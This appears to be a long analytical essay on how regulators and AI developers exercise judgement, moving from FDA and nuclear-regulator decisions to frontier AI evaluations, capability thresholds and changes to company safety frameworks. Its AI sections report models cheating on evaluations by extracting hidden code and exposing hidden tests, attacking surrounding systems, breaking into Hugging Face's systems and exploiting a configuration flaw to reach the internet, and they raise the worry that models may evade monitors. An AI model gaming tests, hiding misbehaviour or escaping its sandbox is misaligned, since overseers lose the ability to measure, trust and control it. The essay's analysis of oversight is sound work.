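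Later evidence partly supports the surrogate. In a 2022 trial of lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, patients declined 27% less than those on a placebo. But several earlier amyloid drugs had failed, so in 2021 the FDA could not be confident that removing amyloid would help patients. It ordered a further trial to find out whether aducanumab works, but Biogen dropped the drug in January 2024 without finishing the trial, so the answer is still unknown.

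The conflicting trials, the vote and the change of route were all public within hours of the approval. The briefing document included a dissent by one of the FDA's statisticians. But it took congressional investigators with access to more than 500,000 documents to establish how often the two sides of the working group had met.

### The two-month rule for Covid vaccines

The FDA had resisted much more a few months earlier. In September 2020 it sent the White House draft guidance on emergency authorisation of Covid-19 vaccines. Companies would have to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose, because most serious vaccine side effects appear within about six weeks. That made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November almost impossible. White House officials objected to the clause and held up the guidance, and President Trump said the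 plan sounded like "a political move".

On 6 October the FDA included the two-month criterion in the briefing papers for its vaccine advisers' meeting later that month and posted the papers online. The White House cleared the guidance the same day.

Once the rule was public, blocking the guidance achieved very little. The companies knew what to submit, and several had already pledged not to seek approval before they had adequate safety data. The advisers had a criterion for judging applications. Officials could still have authorised a vaccine early, but only by visibly overriding the rule weeks before an election, with doctors and the press watching. Because no company had results yet, nobody could say that the FDA had designed the rule to hold back a particular vaccine already shown to work.

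The rule could have led to more deaths, because Covid was killing more than 1,000 Americans a day by mid-November. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on the 20th, once it had the follow-up data. The rule therefore delayed the application by at most eleven days, when few doses were available. That delay seems reasonable for a vaccine that the authorities were about to offer to hundreds of millions of healthy people, many of them wary.

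The FDA reviewed both the vaccines and aducanumab, and in both cases the law gave it room for judgment. It said what evidence it would accept for the vaccines before anyone had any, but it settled on the surrogate endpoint for aducanumab after the evidence it had first asked for had failed to convince its advisers.

### A deadline for the nuclear regulator

A president can also leave the standard to the regulator and change the conditions in which the regulator works. On 23 May 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors in the United States, and until then had taken several years to decide most applications. The order gives it at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and a year to decide whether an old one may keep running. These deadlines pause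 only for a failure by the applicant. The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order calls for caps on those fees so that the NRC can't bill for a review that drags on. The order also required the NRC to rewrite all its regulations within 18 months while cutting staff.

A deadline can let more bad designs through, even though it doesn't oblige anyone to approve them. Suppose reviewers need 1,000 hours on average to find a certain serious flaw, and are equally likely to find it in any hour. The chance that they miss it in $h$ hours is then $e^{-h/1000}$, which is about 5% after 3,000 hours and 22% after 1,500, with no change to the safety standard. But if half of those 3,000 hours went on paperwork, removing the paperwork would not reduce safety, and supporters of the order believe this is roughly the situation.

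In his order, Trump also makes a broader case against the NRC. Of the reactors the United States authorised between 1954 and 1978, companies completed 133. Only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump blames the NRC for guarding against remote risks while ignoring the harm from alternatives such as fossil fuels, which pollute the air. That last argument is serious, because a reactor that never opens can't replace a coal plant. But cost overruns and cheap gas also discouraged utilities from building reactors, so the slump is poor evidence of how much the NRC's caution contributed.

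### Radiation limits that stay while the duty beneath them goes

The order's most specific complaint concerns the linear no-threshold model, the assumption that every dose of radiation adds to the risk of cancer in proportion to its size. With a commonly used estimate,

$$\text{added lifetime risk of fatal cancer} \approx 0.05\% \times \text{dose in rem}.$$

A worker may receive up to 5 rem a year, which on this estimate adds 0.25%. The limit for the public is 0.1 rem, about a third of what an average American gets from natural sources. Licence holders must also keep doses below these limits "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). The order calls both the model and the ALARA duty flawed. At such low doses, any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from the ordinary rate, so it is hard to tell from the data whether the model is right.

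In July 2026 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed to abolish ALARA, the duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". The proposed rule would keep the numerical dose limits but replace ALARA with graded steps that get stricter as doses approach those limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was removing "unnecessary ambiguity" and leaving the limits unchanged, as quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA*.

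The proposal would keep the numerical limits, but it would let workers exceed some annual limits if their total over several years stayed within bounds, and it would allow case-by-case variances in the limits for the public. Current rules already contain similar exceptions, so this change is probably one of degree. Dropping ALARA matters more, since most workers receive far less than 5 rem. If 1,000 workers received 5 rem each in a year instead of 0.5, their employer would still be within the limits, but the linear model predicts 2.5 eventual deaths instead of 0.25.

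The NRC proposed to keep using the linear model, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk* (2026) treats this as proof that the agency bent to political pressure while confirming the science. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which promotes advanced reactors, also wants to keep the model and has concerns about other parts of the proposal, according to McGuire.

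The NRC justifies the change by saying that "reasonably achievable" is subjective, so inspectors enforce it unevenly and companies overspend on reducing tiny doses. A vague rule can be a bad one, but the agency expects the whole package to save the industry only about $9.5 million a year, which is trivial next to the cost of a single reactor. Savings that small don't suggest that ALARA stopped anyone from building. Nieh hopes clearer rules will help developers of new designs move faster, and the estimate may not include that saving.

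### What the NRC has finished, and who can check it

The rewriting was due by 23 November 2026. In March, NRC officials said they were on target (American Nuclear Society, *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline*, 2026). By September, Nieh expected the work to run "well into next year" (Murphy, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, 2026). At that point, the agency planned to finish the radiation rule on 17 February 2027 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline*, 2026).

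The rules it did complete in 2026 mostly concern procedure:

- In April it loosened the format of the hearings it must hold before it licenses a reactor.
- In October it let applicants reuse test data from reactors that the Energy and Defense Departments had tried out.
- In November it set strict completion dates for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, usually within an 18-month or 12-month schedule.
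- Also in November, it narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of independent experts. That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December.

Trump ordered the NRC not to revisit risks that the other departments had already dealt with, but public comments made some difference. After critics warned of lower safety standards, the NRC added a passage to the October rule confirming that applicants must still meet every existing requirement, and promised to keep making independent reviews, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. It also dropped a plan to limit which non-lawyers may represent a party at a contested hearing, as National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains.

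Concerns about the NRC's independence go beyond any single rule. Trump fired NRC commissioner Christopher Hanson in June 2025. A separate order now requires the agency to send its draft rules to the White House for review, and the NRC (2026) acknowledged in a letter to state radiation officials that this changes how and when it consults others. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, concluded in September 2026 that Trump's orders had "compromised" the agency's political independence. Nieh rejects that, and told Murphy that the NRC makes and owns its decisions and will spend more than 18 months on an application if safety requires it.

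His assurance is hard to check from outside. Anyone can read the new rules, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) tracks how many days each draft has spent at the White House, but the day count doesn't show what officials there asked the NRC to change. It is even harder to see how carefully engineers examined a reactor. One commissioner, Bradley Crowell, told Congress in May that the people the agency had lost were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts.

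The advisory committee is one of the few bodies that can check the engineers' work. Under the November rule, it will no longer automatically review applications to extend a reactor's licence, and it will lose its power to recommend a new regulation and get an answer within 90 days, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The NRC estimates that the changes will save about $390,000 a year, but the agency will lose a regular source of outside evidence on whether faster reviews are missing anything. Serious reactor accidents are so rare that the accident record won't supply that evidence for decades.

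## What counts as passing a frontier AI evaluation, and who decides?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has the legal power to refuse a reactor a licence, whatever pressure it is under, but the company that builds a frontier AI model decides whether to release it. Most large developers make that decision under a safety framework, a published policy that usually sets capability thresholds and the steps the company will take when a model reaches one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that also tests models, counts 12 companies with such a policy, nine of which define capability thresholds.

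A developer gets from a test to a release in roughly seven steps, each of which requires judgement. The developer chooses a harm, builds tasks that stand in for it, draws out the model's best performance, scores the runs, compares the result with a capability threshold, checks the safeguards against a standard, and decides whether to release the model.

### From a harm to a set of tasks

Most developers test whether their models can help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, but they differ on what else they cover. OpenAI's main framework tracks only those three areas, with chemical weapons added to the first. Google DeepMind's also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026, includes manipulation and loss of control in its risk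 tiers. OpenAI (2026) presented it as an explanation of how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the EU, which probably accounts for the longer list.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real power grid or make a real pathogen, so they need tasks that resemble parts of the harm. For biology, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) suggests checking whether a model can help someone design a weapon, obtain the materials or fix a failed protocol. The Forum, an industry body of large developers, concedes that a single test is unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed the threshold, and that it is still unclear which combination of evidence would. High scores on such tasks may also overstate the danger, because someone with good advice would still need a laboratory.

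Tasks also lose their value as models improve. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how much a single task helps to tell the strongest models apart:

$$d = \phi(\theta - c)\,(1 - z),$$

where $\theta$ is the task's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the leading models, and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models could prepare for the task in advance. The function $\phi$ is highest when difficulty matches ability. A task that every leading model solves therefore contributes almost nothing, and neither does one whose answer was in the training data. (The formula is a theoretical assumption, which the paper doesn't fit to test results.)

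OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for hacking ability in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score can't show how much more the model could do, and OpenAI was also concerned that some of the material had been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and also found and used two previously unreported flaws.

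Testers also have to measure the most the model can do, which means giving it suitable tools and enough attempts, and keeping it from refusing. Seven of the 12 policies in METR's comparison include a commitment of this kind. But nobody can prove that a better prompt wouldn't have raised the score, so an evaluator has to decide when the effort is good enough.

### Three estimates for one model

Scoring looks like the mechanical part, but in June 2026 one set of runs produced three very different results. METR (2026) wanted to estimate the 50% time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task that the model completes half the time, where length means how long a skilled person would need. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve that amounts to

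$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}},$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $b$ is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the horizon. When $t = h$, the chance of success is one half.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would grade it. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

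| How cheating counts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (runs discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

A hypothetical example shows why the figures differ so much. Out of 20 long tasks, a model solves 4 honestly, cheats on 10 and fails 6. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 40% (4 out of 10) if the evaluators exclude the runs with cheating. Long tasks largely determine a strong model's horizon because it passes nearly all the short ones.

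According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lowest figure puts GPT-5.6 about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The highest figure is nearly seven working weeks.

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, makes sense for measuring whether a model can do a long piece of engineering, since a model that steals the answer hasn't done the work. In a test for danger, the same rule is lenient because it gives the lowest score, even though breaking into hidden files is a skill hackers need. Counting cheating as success overstates the model's ability by crediting it with days of work it never did. METR declined to treat any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

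METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's highest threshold for AI self-improvement. That conclusion may well be right, but METR based it on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the model's developer, rather than on its own test.

### Where to put the trigger

Once there is a score, the developer compares it with a threshold. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task 25% of the time, evaluators run the task 50 times, and the developer restricts any model that succeeds at least $k$ times. If the runs are independent, the chance of triggering the restriction is

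$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{50} \binom{50}{i}\, 0.25^{\,i}\; 0.75^{\,50-i}.$$

The probability of restriction is 83.6% with a trigger of 10 successes and 25.2% with a trigger of 15, so raising the trigger from 10 to 15 makes release more likely than restriction.

The number of attempts allowed can matter even more. If the model gets two independent attempts in each run and needs only one to work, its success rate per run rises from 25% to about 44%, and it reaches the higher trigger of 15 about 98% of the time. A developer that raised the trigger to 15 and doubled the attempts would have made its rule stricter overall.

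More runs would reduce the role of luck. With 200 runs and the triggers kept at the same percentages (40 and 60 successes), the restriction would apply about 96% of the time under the lower trigger and 6% under the higher one. More testing shows more clearly that this model's success rate lies between the two triggers, but someone still has to judge which trigger to use, as with any cut score.

### Thresholds made of words

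Real thresholds rarely contain a count like this. Most describe an ability in words, and some of those words have no agreed meaning. The table uses the term "zero-day", which means a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

| Developer and level | What the model can do | Words to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Develop working remote zero-day attacks on well-defended systems, or give real help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites | "well-defended", "meaningfully" |
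| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | With no human help, find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened critical systems; or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from a broad goal | "many", "hardened", "novel" |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Help novices create a known threat, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021 | "meaningful" |
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (2025) | Help people with basic technical training make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them | "significantly" |
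| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 (2025) | Help actors with low to medium resources enough to add to the harm expected from such weapons | "severe scale" |

The table's description of the High cyber level comes from OpenAI's summary in a post on cyber resilience, and the Anthropic and Google DeepMind wording comes from METR's comparison. The only figure in the table is a date, which matters because a model's "uplift", the extra help it gives an attacker, depends on what the attacker could have done without it. Suppose a novice's chance of making a certain toxin was 2% with the tools of 2021, is 6% with today's, and would be 10% with the new model. The chance with the new model is five times the 2021 figure but less than twice today's. If the baseline keeps moving, each new model could look like a small step while the absolute danger keeps rising. The Frontier Model Forum recognises this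 problem, but adds that a fixed baseline year may become too rigid as other risks change.

The Forum also admits that "significant" has no agreed definition, so each developer decides for itself how much uplift is too much. Two companies could therefore reach different findings from identical results without breaking their own rules. Microsoft argues in its framework that this kind of wording leaves room for different models while people are still learning how to assess them. This is reasonable, since a fixed score on a test like ExploitBench could have been out of date within months, whereas "many hardened systems" remains a usable threshold even after every model scores 100%. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on numerical benchmarks than most developers, so their thresholds are more likely to become outdated in this way.

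Anthropic has since replaced the policy that contained CBRN-3. Its newer thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 cover chemical and biological weapons. A third threshold, for AI research, is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. Anthropic has applied all three to Claude Opus 5.5.

To test for a sustained doubling in the rate of AI progress, someone has to choose what to measure and how long "sustained" is. Suppose an index of AI ability normally rises by 15 points a year, or 3.75 a quarter. One unusually good model that adds an extra 4 points would make progress look twice as fast over a single quarter, but only about 27% faster over a whole year.

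OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes capability thresholds for all developers to share, based partly on a measure called perplexity. Perplexity shows how well a language model predicts a text:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th word (or piece of a word) that actually came next. A model that gave each of them a chance of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower figures. Developers could calculate this on the same text, which would leave less room for argument than "meaningful" does. But a model can also become more dangerous through better tools or further training on hacking tasks without getting any better at predicting ordinary text. OpenAI accepts that someone will still have to interpret the measurements.

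### How Astra reached Critical and still passed

Astra is the clearest case so far of a developer applying a threshold defined in words to a model it wanted to release. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on test results and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached it, its first model to do so.

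The evidence came from expert-led exercises as well as benchmarks. In a hardened browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a file. In a hardened operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control. OpenAI interpreted "many" critical systems cautiously, although a manager in a hurry could have argued that one browser and one operating system did not qualify. The finding delayed parts of the model's development.

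The finding did not rule out a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The release therefore depended on the safeguard standard, which is also qualitative. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI judged that Astra's met this standard.

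The supporting evidence includes tests with prompts designed to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but if each attempt were independent, an attacker who tried 20 times would have about an 83% chance of getting past the refusals at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other defences, including automated classifiers and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking functions. Still, the framework doesn't explain why 91.5% is enough, or whether 85% would have been. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, criticised this gap in 2025, noting that the sections on safeguards don't specify how confident OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

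OpenAI also had to show that Astra wouldn't cause harm on its own initiative. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI adapted the hardest tasks from that test to see whether a model could be drawn into attacking the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

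Even a result of zero in 50 tests, for instance, would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6%. METR described a deeper problem in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too, but it warned that if later models misbehaved much less, they might have learned to evade detection. The score can't show whether Astra is better behaved, as OpenAI believes, or recognised the traps.

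Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The safeguards can also interrupt users' legitimate tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A company that only wanted to approve the model without scrutiny would be very unlikely to have added these safeguards.

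OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company has since held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet its safety standards. Models now need a safety review before they move from research to internal use and from there to customers. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also calls for structured safety documentation before certain frontier training runs continue, though the company was still developing the framework. The rules for Astra's successors may also change. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its main framework, but no replacement seems to have appeared by early December.

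### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence. It can recommend anything from approval to another round of testing, according to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company's leaders then accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process. The same leaders are responsible for the company's revenue and competitive position. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that the advisory group "may" review the company's determinations, so it is unclear whether the group reviews every decision.

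It is also uncertain who prepares the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outside evaluators can find and report problems, but they have no veto, and they may need the developer's approval to publish. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR and OpenAI informally understood that this review covered only confidential information, and METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warned readers not to mistake its work for formal oversight.

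In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out their tasks:

- Apollo checks whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
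- METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward).
- Transluce examines the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire analyses what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

These assessors see much more than an outsider normally would, including unreleased models and training data. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's pledge. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi points out that each assessor works within an agreed scope and that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks, and Transluce can't tell the public what it finds about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

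Apollo's terms allow OpenAI to ask it to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, which METR's earlier terms did not guarantee.

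Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the structure still makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They have a grievance, but they also worked closely on an outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach and saw how such access works in practice. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled that the assessors were haggling over small improvements in access even though Altman had already promised them far more.

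The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can examine a model and report its findings, but it can't block the release. The US Commerce Department also has a testing unit. California requires large developers to publish and follow a framework with thresholds for catastrophic risk, but it lets the developers set those thresholds.

The EU's code of practice is more specific about form, requiring developers that sign it to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one the model hasn't reached. Critical is the highest tier in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, so the company would need to add another for Astra's hacking ability, unless its newer governance framework already has one.

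Governments can also sue afterwards. ITPro reported in November that California was suing OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general had described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Such a suit could make it more expensive for developers to break a published framework, but would be harder to win against a developer that had followed a lenient one.

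## Have AI companies loosened their own criteria?

AI companies write the safety frameworks they apply to their own models, and can change them without anyone else's approval. Anthropic and OpenAI have both made changes that would allow more models to pass. But in 2026 both also held back work even though doing so put them at some disadvantage, so they don't drop every rule that is inconvenient to them.

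### A footnote about insiders

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and a set of protections for each, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level.

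The ASL-3 protections include a security standard that specifies which attackers Anthropic must be able to stop from stealing a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Until 14 May 2025, a footnote to the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as an expert employee working for a foreign government. That day, Anthropic amended the footnote to exclude insiders who were either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its version history.

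Eight days after the revision, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. The revision may have been correct, since Anthropic could have learned while building the defences that stopping a skilled employee was impractical, or unnecessary for a model of that kind. But outsiders had about a week to notice the new wording and object before the company applied it.

### The end of the pledge to pause

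In October 2024 Anthropic restated its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". It dropped that commitment in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't promise to follow alone.

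The two lists can differ greatly. For a model that could dramatically speed up AI research, the industry list calls for a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe with it. Making that argument would probably require security good enough to stop most hacking by those states. Anthropic's own plan for such a model includes ambitious security research, complete logs of its AI development and systematic tests of its models' behaviour.

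Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, meaning no competitor will soon have such a model, or if every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that it is safe. The policy does not promise a delay in a close race against a careless rival, when pausing would put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage. Version 3.1, released in April, states explicitly that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it sees fit.

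Anthropic took on new reporting duties in exchange. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report that sets out its evidence on each threat, the risk that remains after safeguards, and why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. It must acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are just as dangerous. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the comparison with rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Outside review is required only when a report covers highly capable models and the company has cut so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge the report's conclusions.

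Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. One goal was to find ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do the same. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists the changes to the policy since the last report and includes Claude's own review of the main risk assessment. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of an Anthropic risk report but agreed that the risk was low. Outsiders therefore have a good deal of material to challenge. Still, the arrangement resembles that of the hypothetical boiler regulator in the first section, who publishes every test result but no longer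 shuts boilers down.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, replies that the old pledge was never as firm as people thought. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, he points out that Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if other developers did not make similar ones. He is right about the old text, but a reader who took the pledge at face value in 2023 expected a pause that Anthropic no longer promises.

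### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that a developer pausing alone may make the world less safe. The developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and its influence on policy. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

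Suppose a careful developer's next model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and a careless rival's has a 3% chance, for a total of about 4%. If the careful developer pauses, its 1% is removed, so the total rises only if the pause pushes the rival's risk above 4%. That could happen if, perhaps, the rival wins more customers and spends the money on moving faster. Nobody knows the real figures, so a pause could raise or lower the total risk.

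The argument also gets weaker as the careful developer's own model becomes more dangerous. If that model carried a 5% risk, the rival's risk would have to rise from 3% to more than 8% before a pause did net harm. A pledge to pause applies when a developer's safeguards are inadequate, so this is often the relevant case. The calculation also leaves out the chance that a visible pause would persuade governments or rivals to act.

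Any developer can make the same argument about all the others. If each one lowers its protections to match the least careful, the standard falls even though nobody wanted it to. Anthropic's remaining promises partly guard against this, since they commit the company to matching its competitors when all of them are careful.

In November 2026 Anthropic slowed down alone. It delayed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, until January, and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress,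 and that its newly listed shares rose 8%.

A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead, whereas an open-ended pause could outlast the lead entirely. The delay is therefore compatible with version 3.0's case against promising a pause in advance. But it suggests that a leading developer can be more cautious on its own than the phrase "blazing ahead" implies.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

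In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to say it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* interpreted this as a response to growing competitive pressure.

OpenAI attached four conditions to the clause. It would first rigorously confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's version 3.0 because it applies only after a rival has released something, and OpenAI has to announce its response. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met the conditions. It doesn't seem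 to have announced any use of the clause so far.

OpenAI's interpretation of its framework has mattered more in practice. In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cyberattacks. Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model pursuing its own aims. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work independently for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to measure. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that two outside critics read the text and found no ambiguity. Gallagher's organisation, the Midas Project, campaigns against such lapses, but the dispute still shows how a company can relax a rule by reinterpreting it.

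The rating of the models that attacked Hugging Face in July is also in dispute. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol was mainly responsible. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), the Midas Project's founder said that on "a plain reading" the models had reached Critical, since they had worked alone over a weekend and chained several unknown flaws. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's specific questions. It later called Astra its first Critical model, so it had not given the July model that rating.

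### What the August rewrite has changed

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the attack and the early evidence about Astra as the reasons. The new framework is supposed to cover training as well as deployment and to fit more capable models.

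Nobody can compare the old and new thresholds until the new text appears. OpenAI was still using the old labels in November, when it released GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical for cybersecurity, to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

OpenAI immediately made its practices stricter. It now isolates model-written code more thoroughly from the internet and its own networks. Automated monitors watch all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that give tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If they flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI also requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, whereas it previously concentrated its monitoring on the runs it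 considered riskiest.

### Training pauses and a shelved model

In the same August announcement, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold while it checked its safeguards and the models' behaviour in smaller runs. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls this the first time the company had paused any AI development over safety concerns.

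It's less clear whether the pause fulfilled the framework. The magazine says OpenAI had committed to pausing development once a model reached Critical, to give itself time to work out further protections. OpenAI paused much of its Astra work but let training and evaluations continue where they met the new security requirements. It could argue that those requirements supplied the necessary protections, though it had written them only weeks earlier.

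In a longer interruption in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a configuration flaw to get limited internet access, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese report on the company's account.

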